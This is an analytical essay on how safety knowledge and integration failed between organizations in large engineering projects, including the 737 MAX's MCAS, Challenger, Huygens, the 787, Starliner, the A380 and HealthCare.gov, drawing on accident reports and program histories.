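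The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators and NASA experts, examined the certification for the FAA. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments as MCAS changed and did not adequately review its design assumptions. Certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension to low speeds. Boeing replied to the House committee that it had told regulators about the wider range many times and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer who heard about the change in a briefing would still not have found it in the documents used to judge whether MCAS was safe.

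A few hours after senior managers approved the MCAS redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, saying that it activated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. Most MAX pilots therefore did not know that MCAS existed, although Boeing was counting on them to correct it if it malfunctioned.

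The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had reused data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without examining in enough detail whether they suited the new aircraft as a whole. The Ariane engineers had made a similar mistake with software from Ariane 4. But Boeing did not carry over every safeguard from the earlier MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 refueling tanker, which used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the column.

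Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, was responsible for the design and its certification, but he lacked some of the information he needed to integrate the system. The engineers reported to the heads of their own disciplines, and Teal said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". He told the House committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic.

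### What the regulator could see

The FAA examined the MAX as a modified version of the 737, which dated from 1967. Under the changed product rule, a manufacturer can certify a modified version of an approved design by assessing the changed parts and whatever they affect. Parts judged unaffected can keep their earlier approval, in some cases under older regulations. The international team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with how changes added up, how systems interacted or how the crew would cope. The team recommended evaluating every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew.

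MCAS was split between two certification plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the automatic flight controls. The FAA originally kept approval of both safety assessments for itself, but it handed that approval to Boeing in the last months before certifying the aircraft in March 2017. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups received only pieces of the information. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on unusual or difficult features of the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS. The international team thought a paper on it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots move with the column.

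Boeing's wording contributed to this. In 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing has responded that it repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and described it as new. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its harshest conclusions about motive deserve some caution, but its account of the 2013 agreement rests on Boeing's own meeting notes.

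After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed the MCAS certification and, in a draft report, found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violation of the rules. The certification process covered many separate requirements, but no one checked whether ordinary pilots could handle a false sensor reading.

### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to show pilots an AOA Disagree alert when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The readings exceeded that difference on both accident flights, but the alert could not appear on most of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft.

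The fault came from a misunderstanding between Boeing and its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace. The alert was standard equipment, while a dial showing the angle of attack was optional. In early 2014, Boeing's requirements tied the alert to the dial. Collins later asked for clarification, Boeing said the two should be separate, and Collins delivered software that worked that way. Boeing then reported that the alert could appear when one sensor was providing no valid data. Collins fixed this in July 2015 by having the software check that the dial was displayed before showing the alert, which tied the two together again. Boeing tested the fix, saw that it solved the reported problem, and accepted it. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial, so the alert did not work on the rest.

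Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017 and postponed correcting it until 2020. It did not tell airlines or the FAA before the Lion Air crash, and in August 2018 it produced a manual for Lion Air that described the alert as working.

It is uncertain how much the alert would have helped. Boeing and the FAA did not consider it critical to safety, and it did not require any particular action from pilots. Indonesian investigators thought the crew understood the situation less well without it. The alert might have been more useful on the previous flight, a day earlier, when it could have led mechanics to the faulty sensor.

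### How much was the crew's fault?

Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to a sensor that failed just after takeoff and sent false data to the flight controls, according to the state news agency's summary in ENA (2022). The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central but thought the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew. Ethiopia left these comments out of its report, so the NTSB published them itself, as NTSB (2022) explains, and added further objections in NTSB (2023). The French investigation agency, the BEA, likewise criticized the lack of analysis of the crew's training and experience, and concluded that the crew's inadequate actions and poor coordination had played a part, according to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023).

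The criticism is reasonable. Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, so investigators needed to ask whether the pilots had received it and practiced using it. An airline that does not pass on such information has failed on its side of the interface. The BEA also had little reason to protect Boeing, whereas Ethiopia's government owns the airline and so had an interest in the findings.

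But Boeing's assessment had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, so evidence that a crew did neither counts against it. The NTSB had itself written in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error. A relative of one victim feared that the dispute would create doubt about the main cause, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

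The American and French agencies also thought that a bird had struck the sensor. That would make relying on one sensor harder to defend, because such damage was a known risk. The House committee cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft.

### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had revised MCAS. The new version resembles the tanker's in several ways.

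| | KC-46 tanker | MAX as delivered | MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One per flight | Two, compared with each other |
| Activations | One at a time, without repeats | Repeated while the reading stays high | One each time the angle becomes high |
| Pulling back on the column | Switches MCAS off | Does not switch MCAS off | Can always counter the movement |

The new software disables MCAS if the readings from the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so neither accident flight's readings would have activated it. The FAA also required a working AOA Disagree alert, revised procedures and simulator training for pilots.

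In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. It also directs the FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes, and to work with other countries on revising the changed product rule.

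The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for organizing alerts. Congress then exempted two MAX models still awaiting certification. In return, it required the MAX fleet to get an additional, calculated measure of angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. These changes address the many warnings that Boeing had left out of its tests.

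A broader FAA rule on safety assessments took effect in September 2024. It mainly concerns faults that stay hidden until a second failure makes them dangerous, but a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS without a second failure. Manufacturers must still judge how severe a failure would be to determine which safeguards the rules require, and that judgment can depend on what they expect pilots to do.

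## Accident investigations: safety knowledge lost between organizations

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing knew things about the aircraft that the FAA, the airlines and the pilots did not. Official inquiries into other projects describe similar gaps. In some cases, nobody had written the knowledge down. In others, one organization had it on file but the people who needed it never saw it, or they heard it and decided that it didn't matter enough. A remedy for one of these problems can fail to fix another.

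### Challenger and the 53-degree warning

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and cold rubber is stiffer and slower to close a gap.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had learned that the temperature at launch time would be about 26 °F. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53 °F, and an unusual amount of soot had blown past the first seal. In a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the engineers recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53 °F.

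Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The managers' objection had a technical basis, since a booster launched at 75 °F had also leaked soot, and the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had no data to quantify his concern when asked. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. One of its senior managers told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation while two engineers were still arguing against doing so.

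Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. The evidence was too thin to prove either claim, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, did not pass the warning on to the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, because he considered the matter settled at his own level. When Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but not the O-rings. The launch director, Aldrich and Aldrich's superior at headquarters all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit.

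The senior managers also did not know that Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on further launches after seal damage in 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the log that Aldrich's office reviewed.

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on communication. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work later that year, thought the deeper problem was years of poor technical decisions by people who knew about the joint. The committee's view has merit, because although Aldrich lacked the warning, the managers at Thiokol and Marshall had it and went ahead. The most important reversal also took place inside a single company, so putting the whole project under one organization might not have prevented it.

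### Huygens and a third of a symbol per second

Engineers caught the fault in the Huygens mission in time. NASA and ESA launched the Cassini-Huygens mission to Saturn in October 1997. ESA's probe, Huygens, was to descend by parachute to Saturn's moon Titan and radio its data to NASA's Cassini orbiter, which would relay them to Earth. The Italian company Alenia Spazio built the radio link, including the receiver on Cassini.

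During the descent, Cassini and Huygens would approach each other at about 5.6 km per second. The resulting Doppler shift would raise every frequency in the signal by about 19 parts per million, the ratio of that speed to the speed of light. The data traveled as a stream of symbols (short pulses that encode the bits) on a subcarrier, which traveled on the main radio wave.

| Part of the signal | Planned value | Increase from Doppler shift | Could the receiver follow it? |
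|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier wave | 2,040 MHz | About 38,000 Hz | Yes |
| Subcarrier | 131,072 Hz | About 2.4 Hz | Yes |
| Data stream | 16,384 symbols per second | About 0.3 symbols per second | No |

The receiver had to adjust its clock continually to find where each symbol began, but its adjustments were too weak to keep up with an extra third of a symbol per second. It would have fallen behind and skipped symbols, and each skip would have disrupted the decoding of the surrounding data. Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* that the mission could have lost 80 to 90% of its data.

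In *Model of Receiver Design Flaw* (2004), the ESA engineer Popken traced the fault to a design reused from standard equipment for receiving commands at no more than 2,000 bits per second. At that rate, with one symbol per bit, the same Doppler shift would add only about 0.04 symbols per second, which is much easier to follow. The eightfold increase in the data rate did not prompt anyone to retest the design. The original equipment also had settings that controllers could change by radio. The Huygens version fixed these in hardware, probably because the planned mission did not need them. This ruled out what Popken thought would have been a very easy repair.

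NASA's reviewers never saw Alenia's design. The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* quotes Robert Mitchell, JPL's manager for Cassini, as saying that Alenia regarded JPL as a competitor and treated the design as proprietary. JPL could probably have seen it by signing a nondisclosure agreement. Richard Horttor, a JPL communications engineer, said that his colleagues didn't think this was worth the effort, because they knew how to design for Doppler shift and had never expected it to be a problem. He was sure that they would have spotted the fault immediately if they had seen a schematic.

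This account comes from JPL's side and may put too much weight on secrecy. ESA's enquiry board found that nobody had documented the Doppler requirements. Furniss, in Flight International, quotes the board's view that the problem would probably have been found if anyone on the design team, which included people from Alenia, Alcatel, ESA and JPL, had asked how Doppler shift would affect the data stream. A reviewer with the full schematic would still have needed to think of a requirement that was not in the documents.

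Ground tests did not reveal the problem. According to Popken, engineers varied the carrier frequency but not the symbol rate. A more realistic test would have required taking apart some of the communications equipment and recertifying the spacecraft, and managers decided that the risk did not justify the cost.

Claudio Sollazzo, who managed Huygens operations at ESA, still wanted to test the link during the flight, and the radio engineer Boris Smeds proposed a way to do it. ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005) reports that the mission committee rejected the proposal as unnecessary. Smeds found that JPL's ground stations already had nearly all the equipment, and he got approval six months later. The approved test would have sent only carrier tones, which could not have exposed the fault. Smeds argued for adding a simulated data signal, and in February 2000 a station in California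 sent one to Cassini. The receiver worked normally without a Doppler shift but lost data when the engineers applied the shift expected at Titan.

A joint task force then looked for a fix that left the receiver unchanged. It considered slowing the data rate and padding the data with zeros, but neither was enough. The task force decided to change Cassini's path so that it would pass Titan at a distance of 60,000 km instead of 1,200 km. On the new path, most of Cassini's motion relative to Huygens was perpendicular to the line between them, so it added little to the Doppler shift. The change postponed the landing by about seven weeks and, according to NASA's *Cassini Huygens Mini Case Study* (2013), used much of Cassini's fuel reserve.

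Huygens landed on January 14, 2005. All the data from the planned mission arrived on one of its two radio channels. The other returned nothing because of an unrelated mistake. *Die Huygens-Mission und das Doppler-Problem* (Popken, 2005) explains that nobody had switched on an oscillator in that channel's receiver.

### The 787's batteries

On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in Japan, and regulators grounded the fleet. The NTSB concluded that one cell in the Boston battery had short-circuited internally and overheated, and that the overheating had spread to the neighboring cells. FlightGlobal quotes the board's finding that Boeing had failed to design for the worst effects of such a short circuit and that the FAA had failed to notice.

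GS Yuasa in Japan made the battery for the French company Thales, which supplied part of the electrical system to Boeing. GS Yuasa was in the best position to know how a cell fails, but Boeing, two contracts away, had to judge what the failure would do to an aircraft.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that a short circuit inside a cell might release smoke but would not start a fire or spread. It based this assumption partly on a development test in which engineers drove a nail into a cell. Boeing predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, according to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*, but the 787 fleet had two in its first 100,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000.

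There was no good reason to believe the assumption, though no supplier seems to have had a clear warning that Boeing ignored. *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (AIN, 2014) reports that the NTSB also criticized the guidance that manufacturers had for choosing and justifying "key" assumptions. Regulators can't easily challenge an assumption that reaches them without its supporting evidence, especially if they don't specialize in batteries. When the 787 returned to service, it had better insulation between the battery cells and a steel enclosure that vented smoke outside the aircraft. These changes protect the aircraft even if engineers are wrong again about how a cell fails.

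### Starliner's clock and thrusters

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew in December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket from another company, United Launch Alliance. The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock from the rocket's, but its software read the time too early in the countdown, so the clock was about 11 hours wrong. After separating from the rocket, the capsule acted as if it were at a different stage of the flight. It missed an engine burn and used so much fuel on small corrections that it could not reach the station.

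Boeing had tested the capsule's software together with the rocket's, but only up to separation, and had tested later stages of the flight in separate pieces. John Mulholland, Boeing's program manager, told reporters in February 2020 that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. His team had thought shorter runs would work better. The wrong clock had no visible effect until after separation, so the joint test ended just before the error would have appeared. Mulholland acknowledged that continuing the test through the first engine burn would have revealed it.

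Boeing ran end-to-end software tests before the next flight, which was uncrewed and reached the station in 2022. On the first crewed flight, in June 2024, several thrusters stopped working as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily lost some of its ability to maneuver. NASA brought the capsule back without its crew after 93 days, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after about nine months in space.

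On February 19, 2026, NASA published the findings of an independent investigation into the crewed flight test of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (testing that shows a part can withstand the conditions of its use) and cultural problems, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). They also faulted NASA, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) describes criticism of the agency's leadership and culture. In a statement reproduced in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said, "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space."

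Starliner's thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights, so Boeing and NASA had seen evidence of trouble before they put a crew on board in 2024. They seem to have discounted what they knew more than they lacked knowledge. NASA classed the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, a broad category that also includes the loss of Challenger, though nobody died on Starliner.

### Which remedy fits which loss

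Telling organizations to share more will not help if nobody has recorded the fact they need, as with the Doppler requirement that none of the Huygens partners had written down. A realistic test can expose such a gap even if nobody knows in advance what is missing, as Smeds's test did and a longer Starliner test would have done. Engineers can then cover the gap in the procedures for later projects. NASA's *Test Telecommunications Links End-to-End, and Don't Forget the Doppler* (2004) recommends both measures.

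Written knowledge has to reach the people who depend on it. ESA's enquiry board recommended settling access to proprietary data at the start of a project, when the customer can still make it a condition of the contract. Within NASA, the Rogers Commission found no system that required every level of management to consider waived launch constraints. If waivers had been reported automatically, Aldrich would have learned of the six whether or not Mulloy thought them important. The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter, who joined late and missed the main design reviews, also needed a way to get information from the spacecraft's designers.

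More reporting does little when the recipient has already heard and rejected the warning. The useful remedy here is a rule, agreed in advance, about who has to prove what. Such a rule would also stop some launches that would have been safe. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, and that a 53-degree limit might mean waiting until April.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, made a better argument that night. He could see why NASA questioned the 53-degree limit, but he understood that the booster was qualified only down to 40 °F, and the forecast was well below that. Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55 °F. The two men disagreed about the booster's operating envelope. If the specification had given a minimum temperature for the O-rings, Thiokol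 would not have needed to prove that the seals would fail.

### What accident reports are good evidence for

Investigators can show in great detail how a failure happened, and sometimes test their explanation. Popken built a mathematical model of the Huygens receiver, and later in-flight tests confirmed its predictions about when the receiver would lose the signal. Accounts of what people told each other are less certain. After Thiokol's first call on the evening before the Challenger launch, one Marshall manager believed the company was recommending a delay, while another on the same call thought it was only raising questions.

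Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Boisjoly was right about the cold, but Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to him that he could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of the six booster joints held. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, acknowledged that he would have had a different attitude if he had known what he later heard in testimony. The commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision makers had known all the facts. That may be true, but some of the support for it comes from officials who had good reason to say afterward that they would have stopped the launch.

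Accident reports also cover only the projects that failed. Almost every large aerospace project divides its work among organizations, so investigators will find such divisions behind almost every accident, even if they make accidents no more likely. If 95 of every 100 projects were divided and all had the same risk, 95% of the failures would still come from divided projects. Investigators also can't work out from accidents alone how often a discounted warning leads to disaster. They would need records of all the launches where an engineer objected, a manager overruled the objection and nothing went wrong.

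## Program histories: the Airbus A380, the Boeing 787 and HealthCare.gov

When large projects go wrong, they more often run late and over budget than end in a crash, and their histories show people coping with bad interfaces for months or years. The Airbus A380, the Boeing 787 and the US government's insurance website HealthCare.gov all ran into trouble when their separately built parts were combined. All three eventually worked, so their histories also show what was needed to fix them.

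### The A380's wiring

Airbus assembled the A380, the world's largest passenger airliner, in Toulouse from sections built in four countries. French plants made the nose, German plants much of the fuselage, British plants the wings and Spanish plants the tail. The aircraft needed 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006). Workers installed the wires in ready-made bundles called harnesses. Designers had to know each harness's exact route, including every bend and bracket, because a finished harness can't stretch.

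Airbus planned these routes in a digital mock-up, a shared computer model of the whole aircraft. Its chief executive, Noël Forgeard, asked engineers in every country to use version 5 of a design program called Catia, but the engineers in Germany kept using version 4. Shelley writes in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that the Spanish offices also used version 4, while the French and British used version 5. As a result, engineers in Hamburg could not add their wiring changes to the mock-up in France. Tom Williams, who took charge of Airbus's production during the crisis, said the German engineers had also put their work into the mock-up in ways that distorted the results.

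The mock-up therefore misrepresented where a harness could go. Williams explained in AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006) that engineers found walls where the drawings showed open space, and brackets that did not fit where predicted. The A380 also had many aluminum wires, which shorten more than copper ones when bent, and the models did not allow for this. Some wires were too short to reach their connections, and others were too thick to make the bends in the design. Williams gave the example of a cable that ran the length of the aircraft and ended half a meter short. The A380 is about 73 meters long, so an error of less than 1% would have made such a cable useless.

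Engineers could not easily find these errors on a screen because they were checking the design against the same faulty model. They found many only when workers tried to install the harnesses in the aircraft sections. Airbus then made things worse by sending unfinished sections to Toulouse to avoid slowing production. Andreas Fehring, who managed the A380 program there, described this policy to Kingsley-Jones of Flight International. Airbus planned for each aircraft to spend about two weeks at the electrical testing station once production settled down. In 2006, aircraft were spending several months there while teams from the other plants did work they should have finished before shipping the sections.

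Repairs were slow. Airbus often had to replace a whole harness, because each extra connection in a wire adds electrical resistance. Fehring calculated that a change taking 100 hours per aircraft would take 1,300 hours in total, since Airbus had already assembled the structures of 13 aircraft.

Airbus had seen signs of this earlier, when rewiring delayed the first flights of its test aircraft by months. In June 2005 it announced that deliveries would be two to six months late, as DW's *Airbus A380 Six Months Behind Schedule* (2005) reported. By October 2006 the delay had grown to two years. Airbus's parent company, EADS, expected to lose $6.1 billion in operating profit over four years, and FedEx canceled its order.

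Fehring blamed the number of changes more than the software. The changes came from flight tests, bench tests and airlines that revised their cabins late, while Airbus was trying to develop the aircraft and increase production at the same time. He had managed a cabin team in Hamburg, so he had some reason not to blame Hamburg, but the two explanations are compatible. Engineers could probably have corrected the mock-up by hand if there had been few changes, but with many changes and a mock-up that Hamburg could not update, any change might produce another harness that did not fit.

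Neither explanation accounts for Hamburg still using the old software. The Seattle Times blamed corporate and European politics as much as the computers. French and German managers shared control of EADS, and workers in the two countries did not entirely trust each other. Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus for about three months in 2006, also attributed the software mismatch partly to the company's incomplete integration, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*. Forgeard had asked for a single design system, but nobody seems to have been able to impose one.

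### A warning before the 787

In February 2001, three years before Boeing launched the 787, one of its senior engineers warned a company symposium about giving too much work to suppliers. The engineer's paper, *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001), drew on the history of Douglas Aircraft, by then part of Boeing. Douglas had built its DC-8 airliner almost entirely in its own plants but had given suppliers much of the work on the later DC-10.

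Hart-Smith's engineering argument concerned parts that don't fit. Every part has a tolerance, the error its drawing allows. If ten parts go in a row and each may be 0.1 mm too long, all ten can pass inspection while the row is 1 mm too long for its space. Workers in the same factory can notice this and adjust. If the parts come from different companies, somebody has to find out whose error it was, change a contract and wait for replacements. Hart-Smith thought this could cost vastly more than the company had saved by designing the parts without considering who would build them.

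He also explained why managers might not notice the cost. A company that buys a section has to write a more complete specification, send inspectors to the supplier and pay for transport. Accountants spread these costs as overhead across the work the company still did itself, instead of charging them to the purchased section. This made the in-house work look expensive and encouraged managers to outsource even more of it.

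Hart-Smith expected the main manufacturer to end up with the losses. It can't let a supplier fail, because its whole production line would stop, so it pays for the overruns and may have to buy the supplier. It has also given away most of the profit. He compared earning 5% on a quarter of the work, which is 1.25% of the work's total value, with earning 15% on a fiftieth of it, which is only 0.3%.

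His evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He wrote that the DC-10's suppliers made all the profits and Douglas absorbed all the overruns, but he cited no financial accounts to support this. The DC-10 also competed with a very similar aircraft from Lockheed, which would have hurt Douglas however it had divided the work.

Hart-Smith supported some outsourcing. He thought it made sense to buy precision parts from a specialist whose machines no single customer could keep busy, and he approved of how Boeing had rearranged work on the 737. Boeing's Wichita plant used to send the fuselage to Seattle in three barrels, which were always slightly misaligned. When Boeing gave Wichita the whole fuselage, it also redesigned the joints so that workers could adjust them. Hart-Smith's rule was that a company that changes who builds what should expect to redesign the interface.

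### What happened on the 787

Boeing outsourced more of the 787 than of any of its earlier airliners. Mitsubishi in Japan built the wings, and Alenia in Italy and Vought in South Carolina built large parts of the fuselage. As risk-sharing partners, these companies paid much of the cost of developing their sections and earned it back as Boeing sold aircraft. They were also supposed to install the wiring and other equipment, so that Boeing's workers near Seattle could join the finished sections in about three days.

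Some of the suppliers' pieces did not fit together, according to a Los Angeles Times column quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. Partners also sent sections without much of their equipment, so Boeing's assembly workers had to finish unplanned jobs that few of them were trained to do. The aircraft Boeing showed the public in July 2007 was largely an empty shell, held together partly by temporary fasteners. It was due to fly within a few months but did not fly until December 2009. The first airline to get a 787 received it in September 2011, more than three years late. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, an academic analysis of the program, calls this the longest delay in Boeing's history. A news report copied in *Boeing outsourcing the 787 cost us between 12 18 billion* put the cost at $12 billion to $18 billion.

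Boeing also had to buy out partners. In 2009 it bought Vought's 787 plant in South Carolina and, later that year, Alenia's half of a neighboring business that joined fuselage sections.

Hart-Smith had predicted the parts that did not fit, the overruns and the purchases before the program began. But big companies receive many warnings, and people remember the ones that came true. Jim Albaugh, who later ran Boeing's airliner business, called the paper "pretty prescient", according to a news report quoted in *More on Boeings 787 design process* (2013). People at Boeing knew of the warning in 2001, when engineers and managers received the paper well, as The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported.

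Boeing had meanwhile gone further in the direction Hart-Smith warned against by selling its Wichita plant in 2005. The plant became Spirit AeroSystems, which built the front section of the 787 and most of the 737's fuselage. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's own factory had removed it so that Spirit's staff could repair faulty rivets, and had put it back without its bolts. That July Boeing agreed to buy Spirit for $4.7 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in December 2025, regaining the plant whose work Hart-Smith had praised, while Airbus took over the parts of Spirit that supplied Airbus aircraft. Ownership should make it easier to redesign a joint or settle who pays for a repair. But the failure to record the panel's removal happened inside Boeing, so ownership alone won't ensure that anyone records such work.

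### HealthCare.gov before the launch

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013, to let Americans compare and buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance programs, was responsible for the site. HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace*, an audit by the inspector general of CMS's parent department, reports that CMS divided the work among 33 companies under 60 contracts. GAO's *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), by Congress's auditors, counts 62 contracts and task orders worth $840 million by March 2014.

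Three of the systems matter most here. CGI Federal built the core system, which decided who was eligible and enrolled them. Another company, QSSI, supplied the login system and built a data hub that checked applicants' details with agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service.

Nobody was clearly responsible for making these systems work together. For a 2016 case study, the inspector general's office, HHS OIG, interviewed 86 people and asked staff who had led the project. Several named positions that had been vacant, and between them they named four different divisions of CMS. The technical leaders at CMS believed the agency was the system integrator. Another CMS official thought CGI Federal was, but the company disagreed, according to The Washington Times (2015).

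This made it hard to settle what the contractors should build. In 2010 some officials expected as few as eight states to use the federal site, but 36 did, and CMS did not have the final list until early 2013. In February 2013 it was still deciding which benefits insurance plans had to include, and in June it was still deciding how a single application form would work. A board was supposed to approve each change to the software, but it often canceled its meetings, and contractors did not always hear about its decisions promptly. GAO found about 40 cases in which CMS staff had ordered extra work from contractors without the authority to do so. This work cost more than $30 million in total, most of it for the core system.

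CMS received 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. One consulting firm's reports on the poor state of the software went only to technical staff, so the senior officials who could have reorganized the project did not receive them. Another firm's advice to appoint a single leader went only to senior officials. In early 2013 CMS did put its chief operating officer in charge, but it did not announce the appointment or relieve her of her other duties.

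CMS never completed an end-to-end test, because the parts arrived too late. It postponed the core system's readiness review from March 2013 to September and then carried out only part of it. Five days before the launch, officials discovered the site could handle far fewer people than planned, and a contractor rented planes to bring in enough equipment to double the site's capacity.

On HealthCare.gov's first day, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, about five times as many as expected. It began to fail within two hours. Six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day.

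The login system failed first, largely because QSSI had sized it using a false interface assumption. QSSI believed that people who only wanted to look at insurance plans would use a planned feature called the "anonymous shopper" and would not have to log in. CMS postponed that feature shortly before the launch, but CMS officials later said that, despite its name, it would have required an account anyway. QSSI had therefore misunderstood how much traffic to expect even under the original plan, and nobody had corrected it. The login failure also hid other faults, because programmers had to go through the same login to examine the core system. Once inside, they found that the software sometimes queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries would have been enough.

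### How the site recovered

On October 22, 2013, the government put Jeffrey Zients, an experienced manager from outside CMS, in charge of the repair. CMS also hired QSSI as system integrator. QSSI had inside knowledge of two of the main systems, though it was an odd choice in one way because it had built the login system that failed on the first day. It now had to make sure every contractor knew what the others were doing, what they needed and when they needed it.

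CMS brought the separate control rooms together at QSSI's offices in Maryland, where staff and contractors divided the work by skill, regardless of employer. People who knew the insurance rules sat with the programmers and told them what each part of the site was supposed to do. The board that approved changes began meeting daily. Until then, each contractor could see only its own part of the system, and one engineer said the team had often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS bought tools to monitor the whole system.

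HealthCare.gov was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By December 1 it could serve 35,000 people at once, far fewer than had arrived on the first day, so CMS added an online waiting room for busy periods. By the end of the first enrollment season in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen plans.

The people HHS OIG interviewed agreed that hiring an integrator had helped, but CMS made many other changes at the same time. Expert engineers arrived from technology companies, CMS bought much more computing capacity, and it postponed features such as the site for small businesses. Everyone also knew from the launch which problems were most urgent. One CMS official said the agency had needed an "organizational surge" rather than a technological one, which is plausible given how quickly the same contractors improved the same software. Still, the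 effect of the new structure can't be separated from that of the extra people and computers on the basis of two months of repairs.

### Authority and knowledge

The three projects had different arrangements for managing the whole, and each brought its parts together late.

| | A380 | 787 | HealthCare.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had authority over the whole | Airbus's management, but Hamburg kept its own software | Boeing, with partners doing much of the detailed design | Nobody below the head of CMS |
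| When the parts first met | In a faulty digital model, then during assembly | During final assembly | Just before the launch, and in part only after it |
| Time lost | About two years | More than three years | About two months before the site worked for most users |
| What changed | Engineers moved to Toulouse, and Airbus planned common software | Boeing finished sections itself and bought partners' plants | A new leader, an integrator and a shared control room |

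A system integrator needs both the authority to settle disputes and enough knowledge to anticipate them. Boeing had more authority than the others, since it wrote the contracts. It also required its partners to use the same version of Catia, so mismatched software, the A380's problem, can't fully explain why sections don't fit. But Boeing didn't reliably know how far each partner had got. Hart-Smith had asked where a company would find people able to write good specifications once it no longer built the parts. Similarly, few CMS staff had integrated anything as large as HealthCare.gov, so naming the agency as integrator more clearly would not have been enough.

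Airbus's difficulty was authority. The company did not obviously lack knowledge, since its engineers had been building aircraft across several countries for decades and its managers had recognized the need for common software before the wiring failed. Wings' *Purser shutdown for Airbus* reports that Tim Clark, the president of Emirates, the A380's largest customer, said the repair would need a strong leader free of political interference.

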